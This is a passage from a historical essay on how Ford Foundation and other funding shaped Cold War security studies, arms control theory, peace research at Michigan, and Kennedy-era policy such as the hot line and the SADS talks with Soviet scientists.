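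### Two meanings of stability

Both outcomes of the advertising problem are stable in the economist's sense. If the companies are pushed slightly above zero, or slightly below 50 percent, they return to where they were. In his 2014 dissertation and later research, Wilson argues that scholars borrowed ideas like this from other fields and applied them to nuclear weapons, and that they could have chosen a different version. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, which hosted some of this research, traces the concept of stability to classical dynamics, economics and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Several early arms controllers had doctorates in these fields.

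Schelling had learned to build models of the national economy in the late 1940s. In the simplest of them, people's income determines what they spend, and what they spend becomes other people's income. If they spend half of every extra dollar, $10 of new investment eventually raises income by $20, and if they spend 90 cents, it raises income by $100. The first case is the same calculation as the one in which 10 percent of fear grew to 20 percent and stopped.

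Halfway through his 1958 paper on surprise attack, Schelling switched from the game to a model of this kind, in which each side keeps adjusting to what the other seems likely to do. He concluded that both countries might be safer without warning systems, since a false alarm could start a war. Most of his RAND colleagues would have rejected that conclusion. But the strategists mainly took from him the idea that each side should have protected forces and that neither should be able to destroy the other's. Wilson calls this the static stability of deterrence.

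Wiesner's version, with its thermostat-like feedback, came from control engineering. Applied to weapons, it might mean that two countries with 1,000 missiles each agree on a goal of 200 and remove a quarter of the excess every year. They would have 800 after one year and 650 after two. If inspectors then found 700 in one country, the two governments could change the next year's reductions before the difference became dangerous. (These numbers are also invented.)

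| | Schelling's version | Wiesner's version |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Models of the national economy | Control engineering and cybernetics |
| What has to stay under control | Fear during a crisis | The size of the arsenals over many years |
| Main remedy | Forces that can survive an attack | Continual measurement and correction |
| Can one country begin alone? | Yes, by protecting its own missiles | Hardly, because it must know what the other has |

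The two versions could require opposite policies on secrecy. Missiles moved by rail are safe only if the enemy doesn't know where they are, and Schelling suggested that both countries might agree to give up some kinds of surveillance for that reason. Wiesner's system would not work without good information. The two policies could be partly reconciled, since inspectors could count missiles without publishing their locations, but an arms controller would still have to decide whether secrecy or information mattered more.

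Others used the word "stable" in yet another sense. In 1956 the physicist C. W. Sherwin had described a "truly stable state" as one in which a country's own cities and weapons were safe and its enemy's were not, a condition most people would call superiority. Schelling put Sherwin's article on his 1960 reading list.

Schelling's version prevailed. It gave American strategists a good argument for forces they already wanted, and the government could act on it by itself. Wiesner's depended on the Soviet Union admitting inspectors, which it was reluctant to do. The contest was less sharp than the table suggests, because Wiesner accepted part of the other side's case. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he agreed that he had believed in finite deterrence, the view that a limited number of weapons is enough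 to prevent an attack. He was speaking more than 25 years later, but someone who held both views could have used feedback to reduce the arsenals to a small, protected force.

Wilson's research is good evidence that "stability" was a choice, but weaker evidence that the idea was wrong, since a model borrowed from economics can still describe missiles accurately. The basic reasoning about exposed forces also predated the term, as RAND had applied it to bombers in 1954.

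### What received little attention

Few of these authors wrote about the Soviet Union as a particular country. *Daedalus* had one essay on China and another on smaller powers, but none whose title mentioned the Soviet Union. The spring 1960 reading list had no book or article on Soviet politics or military thought, although Ford had been paying to train specialists on Russia for years. At least in this course, the readings did not bring together the work of the strategists and the area specialists whom Ford supported. Schelling may have talked to colleagues who specialized in the Soviet Union, which a reading list would not show.

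Scholars treated military organizations mainly as something to make more efficient. Schelling's students read about budgets, purchasing and pay, but little about how an air force would behave in a crisis, when commanders have standing orders and a radar operator may be badly trained. In the payoff table, "we attack" is one decision by one government, but many people would have to carry it out, and some of them might act when the president wanted to wait. Schelling often wrote about this danger of accidents and loss of control, but in his models he treated it as a probability to reduce and did not try to explain it.

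*Daedalus* published four essays on domestic politics, but theorists then left the subject out and treated each country as having one set of preferences. That made the mathematics manageable but excluded some obvious questions, such as who would lose a contract if an arms agreement succeeded.

Abolition was discussed but not developed much. Schelling argued that a world authority strong enough to enforce disarmament would need weapons too, and that it might face the same problems as NATO. It might make threats that nobody believed, suffer a surprise attack, or be unable to get its members to agree on a response. These are serious objections, but he raised them as questions in passing, and the three *Daedalus* essays closest to the subject were short. Wilson complained in the Harvard Gazette that the arms controllers closed off more radical change. His complaint therefore applies less to the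 editors, who printed Fromm's essay, than to the strategists, few of whom followed it up.

### Which came first, the ideas or the grants?

Schelling had his method, his main concept and his new subject, arms control, before he worked at a center that Ford supported. He published his first major essay on bargaining in 1956 and another, on limited war, in 1957, both while at Yale. Ford made its grant to the future CFIA in January 1958. Schelling's RAND paper on the fear of surprise attack is dated that April, before the center opened. By December he had applied the same ideas to arms control in "Surprise Attack and Disarmament," also written for RAND. He joined the Harvard faculty in 1959.

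This is consistent with selection, since Harvard hired a man who was already doing the work and he went on doing it. If Ford had steered him, his work should have changed direction after 1959. The clearest change in his teaching was toward voting, taxi fares and embarrassment, topics that nobody at Ford is likely to have asked for.

Ford could still have played an earlier, less direct part through the working capital it gave RAND in 1948, since much of the 1960 reading list came from RAND. But the Air Force paid for most of RAND's work and had its own reasons to worry about vulnerable bombers.

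Participants attributed the new interest in arms control to events. Schelling thought that much of the change in thinking during "the last year or so" came from the official negotiations on preventing surprise attack. *The evolution of disarmament and arms control thought, 1945-1963*, a dissertation, lists the end of the American nuclear monopoly, the hydrogen bomb, the Korean War and the fear of surprise attack, which the first Soviet satellite made worse. Scholars don't always credit their patrons when they explain where an idea came from, so these accounts can't rule out Ford's influence, but they do show that there were enough other causes to explain the interest without it.

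Gerald Holton, the editor of *Daedalus*, wrote that he could not have assembled such a collection a year earlier, and that he had noticed the improvement only in late 1959. That was nearly two years after Ford's grant to Harvard, about the delay one would expect if the money had paid for new work. But several of the main contributors had learned the subject in government, at RAND or in weapons laboratories. The grant may therefore explain only part of the collection, by making it easier for Bowie, Kissinger and, after he arrived at Harvard, Schelling to write for the issue.

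The gaps in the published work are harder to date. The ideas Schelling took from RAND included little about the Soviet Union or military organizations, so Ford's money at Harvard did not create those omissions. It could have helped fill them if one of the two professorships Ford partly endowed had gone to a historian of the Soviet army. Instead, Schelling taught Games and Strategy nine times in the 1960s, where students learned to recognize an arms race in a problem about vitamins.

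## Comparisons: other patrons and the approaches that went without

Three comparisons can help show what difference the Ford Foundation made, since there is no way to observe the 1950s without it. Other patrons funded research on war at the same time, some scholars did it with hardly any money, and Ford ran a large program in a neighboring field where its effects are easier to see. The comparisons are imperfect because the patrons and scholars often met each other. The guests at the Rockefeller Foundation's 1954 conference on international relations, for example, included Robert Bowie, later the first director of Harvard's CFIA, and Don Price, an associate director of Ford.

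### What the universities took from RAND

RAND and the Harvard and MIT centers studied the same weapons in the same years, often with the same people. The main difference was that RAND's customer was the Air Force, which needed to know what to buy and where to put it, and could keep the answers secret. Ford's help with RAND's working capital makes the contrast slightly less clear, but the Air Force paid for the research.

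Game theory was older than RAND. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published its founding book in 1944. Systems analysis, which compares complete ways of doing a military job by their cost and results, was much more RAND's own. In an invented example, the Air Force has $1 billion for bombers that must be able to retaliate after a surprise attack. It could buy 200 bombers at $5 million each and park them in the open, where 10 percent would survive. Or it could buy 100 and spend the other half of the money on shelters, so that 60 percent would survive. The second plan is better because it leaves 60 bombers after an attack, while the first leaves 20.

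That was useful advice for an air force that focused on how many planes it had. The analyst also took the budget, the enemy and the job as given, which is natural when the customer sets all three. A professor with a chair at Harvard had no such customer and could have asked why the two countries were enemies, but Schelling's 1960 course began with problems like the analyst's.

Bargaining theory has more varied origins. Tomas Rangil (2006), in *The Making of a “Science of War and Peace”*, complains that historians who concentrate on RAND leave out the pacifists. Her main example is Kenneth Boulding, a Quaker economist at the University of Michigan. In 1956 the *American Economic Review* asked him to referee Schelling's first essay on bargaining, and he praised it so warmly that the editor printed it almost unchanged. The two men later met on a sidewalk in New Haven. Schelling described an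 argument he had left out of the essay because he couldn't formulate it, and something in Boulding's reply gave him the idea of the focal point, a solution that people can settle on without talking because each expects the other to find it obvious. For example, two people who lose each other in a department store may both go to the main entrance.

Schelling then published two of his central papers, on limited war and on the reform of game theory, in a journal that Boulding edited. Those publications are documented, but the sidewalk story may well be Schelling's own recollection from decades later, since Tomas Rangil thanks him for his comments. The most original theory in Schelling's courses owed something to Boulding, who wanted to abolish war, while RAND mainly gave the universities its way of comparing weapons, a stock of examples and many of its people.

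The mathematical methods would probably have reached the universities without Ford, because the government was spending much more. In *Roundtable Review of Nicolas Guilhot (ed.). The Invention of International Relations Theory*, by Roberts, Berghahn and colleagues (2011), Emily Hauptmann cites official reports that put federal spending on the social sciences at $20 million to $35 million a year in the 1950s. Most of it went to defense-related work that used mathematical models or social psychology. Ford's behavioral sciences program spent $24 million in seven years, or about $3.4 million a year. Scholars disagree widely about what to count as federal spending, but even half the lower figure would be almost three times Ford's.

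Ford's grants were different in kind because they let professors do work that no agency had ordered and publish whatever they found. Without the grants, American universities would probably have had much the same methods, but more of the people using those methods would have worked under contract.

### Rockefeller's alternative

The Rockefeller Foundation had funded the study of power and strategy since the mid-1930s, when Ford was still a local charity. Its grants went to the Yale Institute of International Studies, a small group that wrote and taught about American security. Between 1935 and 1949, the foundation gave the institute four multi-year grants totaling $351,500. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly what Ford gave the CFIA in 1958.

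Rockefeller's money supported a good share of the early literature. In 1946 Bernard Brodie and four colleagues at the institute published *The Absolute Weapon*, which set out the basic argument for nuclear deterrence before RAND had any civilian strategists of note. Two years later the institute started *World Politics*, which became a leading journal. Rockefeller is usually associated with history and philosophy, but it also supported Brodie, the first nuclear strategist, who later recommended economics as a model for strategy.

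A. Whitney Griswold became president of Yale in 1950. He thought that scholars should work alone and that the Yale Institute of International Studies was too close to current policy, and he declined to raise the university's share of the next grant. In April 1951 the institute's director, Frederick Dunn, left for Princeton with five colleagues and opened the Center of International Studies there. Rockefeller supported the new center, and the institute's journal, *World Politics*, moved there too. Bernard Brodie went to RAND. William Fox, the associate director, had already gone to Columbia, where he founded an institute for the study of war and peace, and some of the Yale institute's Carnegie money moved to Columbia too.

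The move from Yale was close to an experiment, because the university changed while the patron and most of the people stayed the same. Griswold's objections led a department's worth of scholars to leave Yale but had little effect on what they studied, since they had somewhere else to go and a foundation willing to pay. Rockefeller influenced the work by choosing a group and continuing to support it, and had no need to tell its members what to write.

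In 1954 Dean Rusk, president of the Rockefeller Foundation and a future secretary of state, brought a dozen people together for two days to discuss whether there could be a theory of international relations. They included the scholar Hans Morgenthau, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, the journalist Walter Lippmann and Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC 68. Most were realists, who hold that states pursue their own interests in a world with no authority above them. Most also distrusted attempts to turn politics into a science. They thought that foreign policy needed judgment and a knowledge of history, and that experts who relied on equations might be dangerous.

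The conference cost about $3,000, and the sociologist Nicolas Guilhot has calculated that the whole effort took little money. In the 1955 fiscal year, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $2.75 million to the social sciences, including $969,100 for international relations. More than half of the international relations money went to the Council on Foreign Relations, which Ford was also supporting. Work on theory received $169,380, of which $100,000 went to one scholar at Notre Dame who studied Soviet Russia and edited a journal. The remaining $69,380 was about 2.5 percent of Rockefeller's social science funding.

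Guilhot still believes that the conference helped to found a discipline, because it connected people who had been working separately. Another reviewer, Robert Vitalis, replies that Americans had been holding conferences and writing textbooks on international relations for forty or fifty years, and that the attempt at a theory opposed to behavioral science failed. Vitalis is more convincing about the discipline's origins. The transcript also shows neither an agreed theory nor a plan to take over the field. But Guilhot and Hauptmann agree about the effect of small grants, and they are probably right. A few thousand dollars spent on bringing like-minded scholars together can do more than the same amount added to one scholar's research budget.

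The historian Volker Berghahn sees the two foundations as patrons of rival camps, with Rockefeller behind the pessimistic realists and Ford behind liberals who believed in progress and wanted to ease Cold War tensions. His evidence for Ford includes an early 1950s project called "The Conditions of Peace." Richard Bissell, who had worked for Ford's president Paul Hoffman on the Marshall Plan and later joined the CIA, wrote a 16-page memorandum for the project, recommending cautious, quiet talks about disarmament. If Berghahn is right, some people at Ford were interested in limiting weapons well before Harvard had a center for international affairs. But this was only a memorandum, and Ford made no large grants for arms control until the 1960s. Guilhot accepts the contrast but points out that the camps overlapped and that both foundations supported the same institutes in Europe.

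Security studies might not have been very different if Rockefeller had had Ford's money. Hauptmann notes that Rockefeller also put about 35 percent of its social science budget into behavioral research during the 1950s, at least as much as it spent on international relations, and she wonders why realism survived at all. Guilhot argues that game theory rescued it. Realists treat each state as a single actor with its own interests and nobody to enforce its agreements, which is also how game theorists describe a player, so Schelling could start from realist premises and draw payoff tables.

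A richer Rockefeller program might have produced more history and less confidence in models. Morgenthau became one of the best-known academic opponents of the Vietnam War, while several officials with more faith in technical analysis helped to run it. But the realists overlooked some of the same things as the strategists. Vitalis observes that scholars before the Second World War had treated imperialism as a main subject (often in openly racist terms), and that the new realists dropped it. Morgenthau's textbook had more than five hundred pages and gave colonialism a couple of them. Neither foundation seems to have corrected this through its theory grants, though Ford's area programs paid for plenty of work on the former colonies.

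### Peace research on a thousand dollars

Peace research is the study of the causes of war and the conditions of peace, usually independent of defense ministries and often critical of deterrence. Ford unintentionally helped start the field in the United States. In 1954 the Ford-funded center for behavioral scientists in California took in its first fellows. They included Boulding; Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist and pacifist who was leaving the University of Chicago because of the anti-Communist purges; and Herbert Kelman, a young psychologist who had helped start a newsletter on preventing war. Another fellow, Stephen Richardson, brought microfilm of his late father's unpublished work.

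Lewis Fry Richardson was a British meteorologist and a Quaker who had tried to describe arms races with the kind of equations he used for the weather. In the simplest version, a country increases its military budget in response to its rival's, reduces it because of the cost, and adds something for its grievances:

change in our budget = *k* × their budget − *a* × our budget + *g*

The rival follows the same rule. Suppose *k* is 0.2, *a* is 0.3 and *g* is $10 billion (again invented). If both countries spend $100 billion, each adds $20 billion out of fear, cuts $30 billion because of the expense and adds $10 billion because of its grievances, so neither budget changes. If *g* falls to $5 billion, both budgets eventually settle at $50 billion. But if *k* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, fear outweighs expense and the budgets rise every year without limit.

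In Schelling's model of surprise attack, governments become safer by protecting their missiles, and the model leaves out the quarrel between them. Richardson's model includes a grievance term, so governments can also spend less on arms by having less to quarrel about. Both models are abstract, and neither requires any knowledge of Russian. The choice of a mathematical method therefore did not determine which questions a scholar could ask.

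Kerman, in *Kenneth Boulding and the Peace Research Movement*, says the fellows decided to turn Kelman's newsletter into the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They based it at Michigan, where Boulding already taught and Rapoport had a new job. James Pollock, the head of the political science department, disliked Boulding's views and thought the journal would intrude on his field, so the journalism department housed it instead. A $4,800 grant from the university's graduate school paid for the planning. Boulding sent an outline to several foundations, and the small Hopkins Foundation funded the first year. It isn't known whether Ford received the outline. If it did, and refused in 1956, that refusal would be better evidence of bias than anything in its published grants.

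The first issue appeared in March 1957. After a year the editors had paid for three issues and had no money for the fourth. They voted to close the journal and were walking down the stairs from Boulding's office when a woman telephoned to offer the last $1,000 of her small family foundation. Boulding ran to call the others back. Soon afterward another donor, who had inherited a million dollars, gave Michigan $65,000, enough to open a Center for Research on Conflict Resolution in 1959.

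Ford did pay for some of what followed. It had already funded an annual faculty seminar that Boulding ran, and in spring 1956 he devoted it to conflict. Kerman names Ford and the Carnegie Corporation as the center's two largest supporters. But most of the known money came through the university. *The Tensions*, Browning's article in a Michigan student newspaper, reports that the center received $170,000 of a $3 million Ford grant to the university in 1961 (about 6 percent), and later $150,000 of a $4 million grant (under 4 percent). The area studies institutes controlled a further $1.75 million for international studies and gave little to anyone else.

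J. David Singer, a political scientist at the center, called the division of the Ford money "intellectually reprehensible." He was criticizing Michigan, because a faculty committee there had divided the money. The dean of the college tried to get the center a firm share of the remaining money but got only a promise that it could apply. The administrator who had worked with the committee thought the center was harder to fit among the departments than an institute for Southeast Asia because the center had a mission.

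| | Harvard's CFIA | Michigan's Center for Research on Conflict Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 1958 | 1959 |
| Starting gift | $500,000 from Ford | $65,000 from one donor |
| Known Ford money in the 1960s | $515,000 in 1965-66 alone | $170,000 and $150,000, through the university; $98,000 for research on race relations |
| Standing in its university | Founded by the dean | Opposed by the political science department |
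| Later history | Still open, as the Weatherhead Center | Closed in July 1971 |

The two centers opened a year apart in the same country, and both used mathematical models and published papers by Schelling. But they differed in nearly everything else that helps a center survive. Bowie had run policy planning at the State Department, while many people at Michigan assumed that anyone who studied peace was a Communist. The funding partly reflected these differences, so the table can't show the effect of the money alone.

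Peace researchers kept pursuing their own questions when they had little money. *Disarmament and the Economy*, which came out of a project at the Michigan center, examined whether the country could convert its defense industry without causing a depression, a question deterrence theorists had mostly not studied. Singer collected statistics on wars from 1815 to 1945. The center refused classified research from the start, although it accepted unclassified work for the Defense Department. Schelling needed no guidance from a foundation to judge whether the center suited him. After attending its opening conference in October 1959, he wrote that he might not share its spirit, because he thought the constructive use of military policy deserved more study.

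Lack of money mostly reduced the amount of work the center did. Professors gave it half their time at best, and it had no fellowships of its own for graduate students. By 1968 it could spend about $22,000 a year on administration. Charles McClelland, who directed the center for a year, wrote that visitors drove hundreds of miles out of their way to see the famous research operation, and that he could only point vaguely toward the back of the building.

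More money wouldn't necessarily have saved the Michigan center. Harty and Modell (1991), in *The First Conflict Resolution Movement, 1956-1971*, conclude that the movement ended because its founders never produced the general theory of conflict they had promised, and because of financial, institutional and political trouble. These causes are connected, since a theory is harder to finish with half-time professors. Still, RAND had far more money and did not produce a general theory either. More money also wouldn't have led the center to fill all the gaps in security studies. Kerman notes that ordinary historical studies of past wars were conspicuously missing from the journal, and few of its early articles were case studies.

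In Europe, governments paid for peace research. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung helped to found a peace research institute in Oslo in 1959, the same year as Michigan's, and it started its own journal in 1964. The Oslo institute and a similar one in Stockholm, both with public support, outlasted the Cold War. Neither the federal government nor any American state supported peace research in that way in the 1960s. The survival of the two Scandinavian institutes is the best evidence that the Michigan center's closing was avoidable, but Norway and Sweden had no nuclear weapons for peace researchers to criticize, and their politicians had less to lose from such work. By funding a similar institute, the American government would have been paying for attacks on its own strategy. A private foundation was the obvious alternative, and Ford did eventually support one program with "peace" in its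 name, at Cornell.

### How Ford changed political science

Hauptmann has made the most careful case that Ford changed the methods of an academic discipline, but she writes about political science, and her account mostly covers the years before the arms control grants. The change she describes is the rise of behavioralism, whose followers studied voters, parties and public opinion, often by survey, and looked for general laws of behavior. Older political scientists had studied constitutions and the history of institutions.

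She uses "influence" to mean something weaker than control. One body influences another by acting on it, even unintentionally. A likeness between a patron's wishes and a scholar's work isn't enough to show influence; one must also explain how their connection produced the likeness. The definition also suits security studies, because it rules out concluding that Ford was responsible simply because it wanted practical knowledge and Harvard supplied it.

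Hauptmann argues that Ford's behavioral funding influenced political science indirectly, through its effect on other disciplines, and she identifies several ways this could have happened. Her case at first looks weak because political scientists had been studying political behavior since the 1920s, and Ford's officers, who thought the discipline backward, gave most of their behavioral money to psychologists and sociologists.

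Ford paid for summer courses to train social scientists in mathematics, and the entry requirement was one semester of college mathematics. Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who both became leading political scientists, applied for the first course in 1953 and won places, but neither attended. Their applications are fair evidence that ambitious scholars thought they ought to know mathematics, but they give little reason to think those scholars learned it from Ford.

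Hiring offers more convincing evidence of funding's influence. According to the historian Rebecca Lowen, Stanford's political science department lost its political theorist when he died in 1957. The department wanted to hire Mulford Sibley, a traditional theorist, along with the behavioralist Heinz Eulau. The provost, Frederick Terman, preferred to fill the theorist's post with a well-known behavioralist who could attract grants, such as Ithiel de Sola Pool of MIT. The department hired both its candidates in 1958. But Sibley was a pacifist who campaigned for a nuclear test ban, the administration considered him a nuisance and a financial loss, and he didn't get tenure. In 1963 and 1964 Stanford hired two prominent behavioralists, Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba.

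Ford had made one sort of professor more valuable to a university than another, and the provost acted on that difference, although Ford had asked no one to get rid of Sibley. Sibley, a critic of nuclear weapons, lost his job partly because he was unlikely to bring in money, and a search of Ford's files for letters about him might turn up nothing. Cases like his are a better starting point for explaining why so few critics of deterrence held posts in American universities than a search for instructions from Ford to Schelling.

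Sometimes a grant protected a scholar's job. Donald Marquis, the psychologist who planned Ford's program, recalled using his own Ford grant to save Samuel Eldersveld, a young behavioralist whom Michigan's political scientists were about to dismiss. Eldersveld later became chairman of the department and mayor of Ann Arbor. Hauptmann does not vouch for the story, but she takes it as evidence that Marquis thought this a proper use of the money.

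At Berkeley, a new institute refused to give the political science department part of its Ford money, and its director asked his fellow directors whether they should try to influence departments' hiring. Hauptmann admits she can't prove the institute advanced behavioralism. Ford offered money to both Berkeley and Stanford, two leading Californian universities, without a formal application from either. Stanford's administrators moved quickly, while Berkeley left its first grant untouched for eight years, so Ford's results depended on whether somebody inside the university wanted what it was offering.

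Hauptmann concludes that Ford's program caused similar ambitions to spread across the social sciences. Her evidence doesn't fully support this, because Carnegie, Rockefeller and the government were also paying for behavioral research, and she has no comparison group of universities that went without such funding. Her examples do show how a patron can change a discipline without changing the minds of the scholars in it.

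### The price of changing direction

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers tried to measure how far scientists will shift their research for the chance of a grant. He used records from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, which accepts proposals on any medical subject but also advertises grants for particular topics. Myers compared those topics with the scientists' earlier work and found that it takes a great deal of money to get a scientist to change topics even slightly. The scientists who pursued the targeted grants also tended to be more productive, which may make up for the extra expense.

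The result fits Schelling, who brought his subject to Harvard with him, and Berkeley, where scholars could satisfy Ford by relabeling a project. But a medical researcher who changes topics may have to replace equipment, staff and years of preliminary data. A theorist in 1958 needed a desk and colleagues to talk to, and Rapoport went from mathematical biology to the study of war in about a year. Getting strategists to change topics should therefore have taken less money. Myers also studied established researchers. A student choosing a dissertation topic has much less to give up, so Myers's estimates are of little use for judging how the prospect of a job at the CFIA affected a 24-year-old.

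The comparisons suggest that the selection of scholars mattered most and capacity second. Rockefeller kept Dunn's group together through a change of university, Harvard hired someone who already worked on strategy, and Stanford replaced a pacifist with people who could win grants. Capacity explains most of the difference between Cambridge and Ann Arbor, where scholars with comparable methods and a serious journal could not keep a center open. There is little evidence that patrons steered established scholars into changing their research. There is stronger evidence that they steered universities, where administrators changed their hiring to suit what foundations would pay for, and the next generation of students learned from the people hired.

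With different funders, the field would probably have used much the same mathematics, because the Air Force was paying for it and the pacifists liked it too, but it might have had more professors who thought deterrence was a mistake. Private donors got Boulding's journal and his Michigan center started. Ford and Carnegie later became the center's largest supporters, but in 1968 it still had little money for running costs. The $400,000 that Ford gave Harvard in 1958 toward two chairs would have covered the center's administrative budget for 18 years.

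## Government decisions: did the scholarship change policy?

At least six members of the Cambridge seminar took full-time jobs in the Kennedy administration. David Atkinson, writing in Epicenter, says one can rarely trace the influence of academic research on a presidency so clearly. But an official who has read a book may ignore it or may already have held its views.

### From Cambridge to Washington

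| Member | Post under Kennedy | Later government post |
|---|---|---|
| McGeorge Bundy | National security adviser | Stayed under Johnson until 1966 |
| Walt Rostow | Bundy's deputy, then head of policy planning at the State Department | Johnson's national security adviser |
| Carl Kaysen | Bundy's deputy, after Rostow | None |
| Henry Rowen | Deputy assistant secretary of defense | Budget Bureau |
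| Abram Chayes | Legal adviser at the State Department | None |
| John McNaughton | Deputy assistant secretary of defense, then the Pentagon's general counsel | Assistant secretary of defense |
| Robert Bowie | No full-time post | Counselor of the State Department |
| Morton Halperin | No full-time post | Pentagon, then the National Security Council staff |
| Thomas Schelling | No full-time post; consultant | None |

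Atkinson's list favored people who took office, so six out of nine isn't a success rate. Two others from the same circle also advised Kennedy, Jerome Wiesner as his science adviser and Henry Kissinger as a part-time White House consultant.

Kennedy's ties to Harvard predated both the seminar and Ford's 1958 grant. *Was the Harvard-Kennedy Connection a Myth?* (Elven 1991) quotes the journalist Theodore White's report that individual Harvard professors had been supplying Kennedy with ideas since 1952. Kennedy was a Harvard graduate and a senator from Massachusetts, so he would have known where to find professors without a foundation's help. By one 1960 estimate, about half of his hundred or so academic advisers came from Harvard. He came to worry about appointing too many people from Cambridge.

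Elven's undergraduate thesis compares works by Kissinger and Schelling with the statements and policies of Kennedy's officials. She expected a strong Harvard influence but found a limited one, more generally academic than specific to Harvard. She also cites Kissinger's complaint that governments ask intellectuals to solve problems but not to help choose the goals. Two authors are a small sample, and similar wording is weak evidence of influence either way. Still, her thesis is one of the few attempts to check claims of influence against what officials said and did.

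The administration rejected some of the circle's advice. In late 1961 Kaysen and Wiesner argued for fewer Minuteman missiles than Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara was requesting. Kennedy sided with McNamara, and the force eventually reached 1,000. Minuteman's silos fitted the theory of strategic stability well, but the Air Force had wanted the missile before the seminar met, and no particular number of missiles followed from the theory. The administration thus accepted the theory's case for protected weapons sooner than its case for restraint.

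The ideas reached readers outside the government. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) reports that the publisher sold out a printing of 20,000 copies of the enlarged *Daedalus* collection in 1961 and printed more. Such sales were very unusual for such a specialized book. They also make the seminar's contribution harder to isolate, since an official could have learned the argument from the book instead.

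### Who thought of the hot line?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hot line on June 20, 1963. In 1970 Schelling told The Harvard Crimson that Harvard's CFIA had prodded Rostow and Rowen, who then persuaded Llewellyn Thompson, the American negotiator at Geneva, to propose the link to the Soviet delegate. Schelling said the Soviet side accepted.

At least one part of this is wrong. Thompson was ambassador in Moscow until the summer of 1962 and then an adviser in Washington. Charles Stelle signed the agreement at Geneva for the United States. Schelling may have confused the two men after several years, or the student reporter may have. Rostow and Rowen could still have pressed the idea on somebody, but many other people were proposing it too.

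| Date | Who | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1960 | Jess Gorkin, editor of *Parade* magazine | A direct line, in an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev |
| 1960 | Gerard Smith, head of policy planning at the State Department | A direct link between Washington and Moscow |
| April 1962 | The American government | Rapid communication between heads of government, as part of a disarmament treaty |
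| July 1962 | The Soviet government | Better communication between heads of government, also as part of a disarmament treaty |
| December 1962 | The American government | A communications link that the two countries could agree on separately |

Gorkin, whose magazine had millions of readers, had no connection to the seminar. Smith had succeeded Bowie at policy planning, so he may have known some of the Cambridge people, but he made his proposal while Eisenhower was still president.

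The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came between the last two proposals in the table. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send and translate, and the Soviet government read some of them over the radio to save time. After that, both governments could see why they might want a faster connection without scholars explaining it to them. The link was also cheap, and it didn't require inspectors or make either side give up weapons.

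Other accounts of the seminar's role don't add much independent support. Atkinson describes Schelling's early interest in such a link, but Schelling was his source. Adler used a 1985 book on crisis control and unnamed interviews, and he thanked Schelling, among others, for comments. The circle probably helped the idea through the bureaucracy in 1961 and 1962. The case would be stronger if Rostow or Rowen had credited the seminar in a memorandum written before April 1962. Even then, the crisis would probably have led to a hot line without the circle's help.

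### Twenty-two days with the Soviets

Ford was more directly connected to SADS because it paid for the meetings. The scientists talked in private and could then report to their governments. Paul Doty led the American side until the meetings ended, and Mikhail Millionshchikov led the Soviet side until he died in 1973.

Missile defense was on the agenda from the start, because both countries were developing interceptors. Strategic theorists argued against building them on grounds that many people found perverse: a shield gives its owner a reason to shoot first and the enemy a reason to build more missiles. In the earlier example with protected forces, an attacker fires all 100 of its missiles, destroys 20 silos and faces 80 missiles in return. If it can also shoot down 80 incoming missiles, nothing gets through when it strikes first, but 20 get through if it waits and its enemy fires 100 missiles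 at its cities.

The table comes from the history and folder list in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the SADS papers, with events outside the meetings added for comparison.

| Meeting | Place | What the governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| June 7–20, 1964 | Cambridge | The Soviet Union paraded an apparent missile defense system that November |
| March 29, 1965 (doubtful) | Moscow | No talks on strategic weapons |
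| December 28–30, 1967 | Moscow | The United States had announced its Sentinel missile defense in September |
| October 30, 1969 | Moscow | The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened less than three weeks later |
| September 17, 1970 | Cambridge | SALT was making little progress |
| August 18–20, 1971 | Moscow | The governments had agreed in May to seek a missile defense treaty |
| July 10–12, 1972 | Moscow | They had signed the treaty in May |
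| February 1–4, 1974 | Cambridge | The treaty was in force |
| February 17–19, 1975 | Moscow | The treaty was in force |
| August 20–22, 1975 | Moscow | The treaty was in force |

The March 1965 meeting may not have taken place, because the Americans held a session to prepare for Moscow almost a month later, on April 25, and the archive lists no formal record of the meeting. Excluding it, the two sides spent at most 22 days in formal meetings before the 1972 treaty, and 14 of those were in June 1964. That is very little time to change a superpower's military doctrine, though the participants also exchanged cables, visited each other and met at the Pugwash conferences.

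On June 8, 1964, the second day of the first meeting, Millionshchikov presented a paper on "The Most Rational Ways of Attaining General and Complete Disarmament." The Americans brought papers on narrower steps, such as scrapping bombers and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet side was thus still starting from disarmament, while many of the Americans had moved on to arms control. Millionshchikov was defending his government's official position, however, and may have thought differently in private.

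For several years, there was no clear sign that the Americans had persuaded anyone about missile defense that June. In October 1964 a Soviet general, Nikolai Talensky, published an article arguing for missile defenses, and the committee filed a copy. At Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected McNamara's case for limiting them. But when SALT began in November 1969, the Soviet government was interested in limits.

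The Moscow meeting of December 1967 came between Glassboro and SALT, when the Soviet position was changing, and Ford's admirers could reasonably cite that timing as evidence of influence. But in the same period the United States planned to install Sentinel at 17 sites, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that it would be better than their own system. The Soviet negotiating position would have looked the same whether officials accepted the stability argument or simply wanted to stop an American program.

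SADS also spent much of its time on other matters. From 1966 it organized meetings with Indian scholars on security and provided the first money for a committee on relations between Japan and the United States. The Americans met among themselves at least ten times between July 1966 and June 1967, once with Senator Joseph Tydings, and had briefings in Washington before some foreign trips. In September 1969 the committee corresponded with a "Gerald Smith," almost certainly the Gerard Smith who had proposed a hot line in 1960 and was about to lead the American delegation to SALT. These contacts may have been as useful as the Soviet ones to a scientist who wanted to influence American policy.

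### Adler's network of experts

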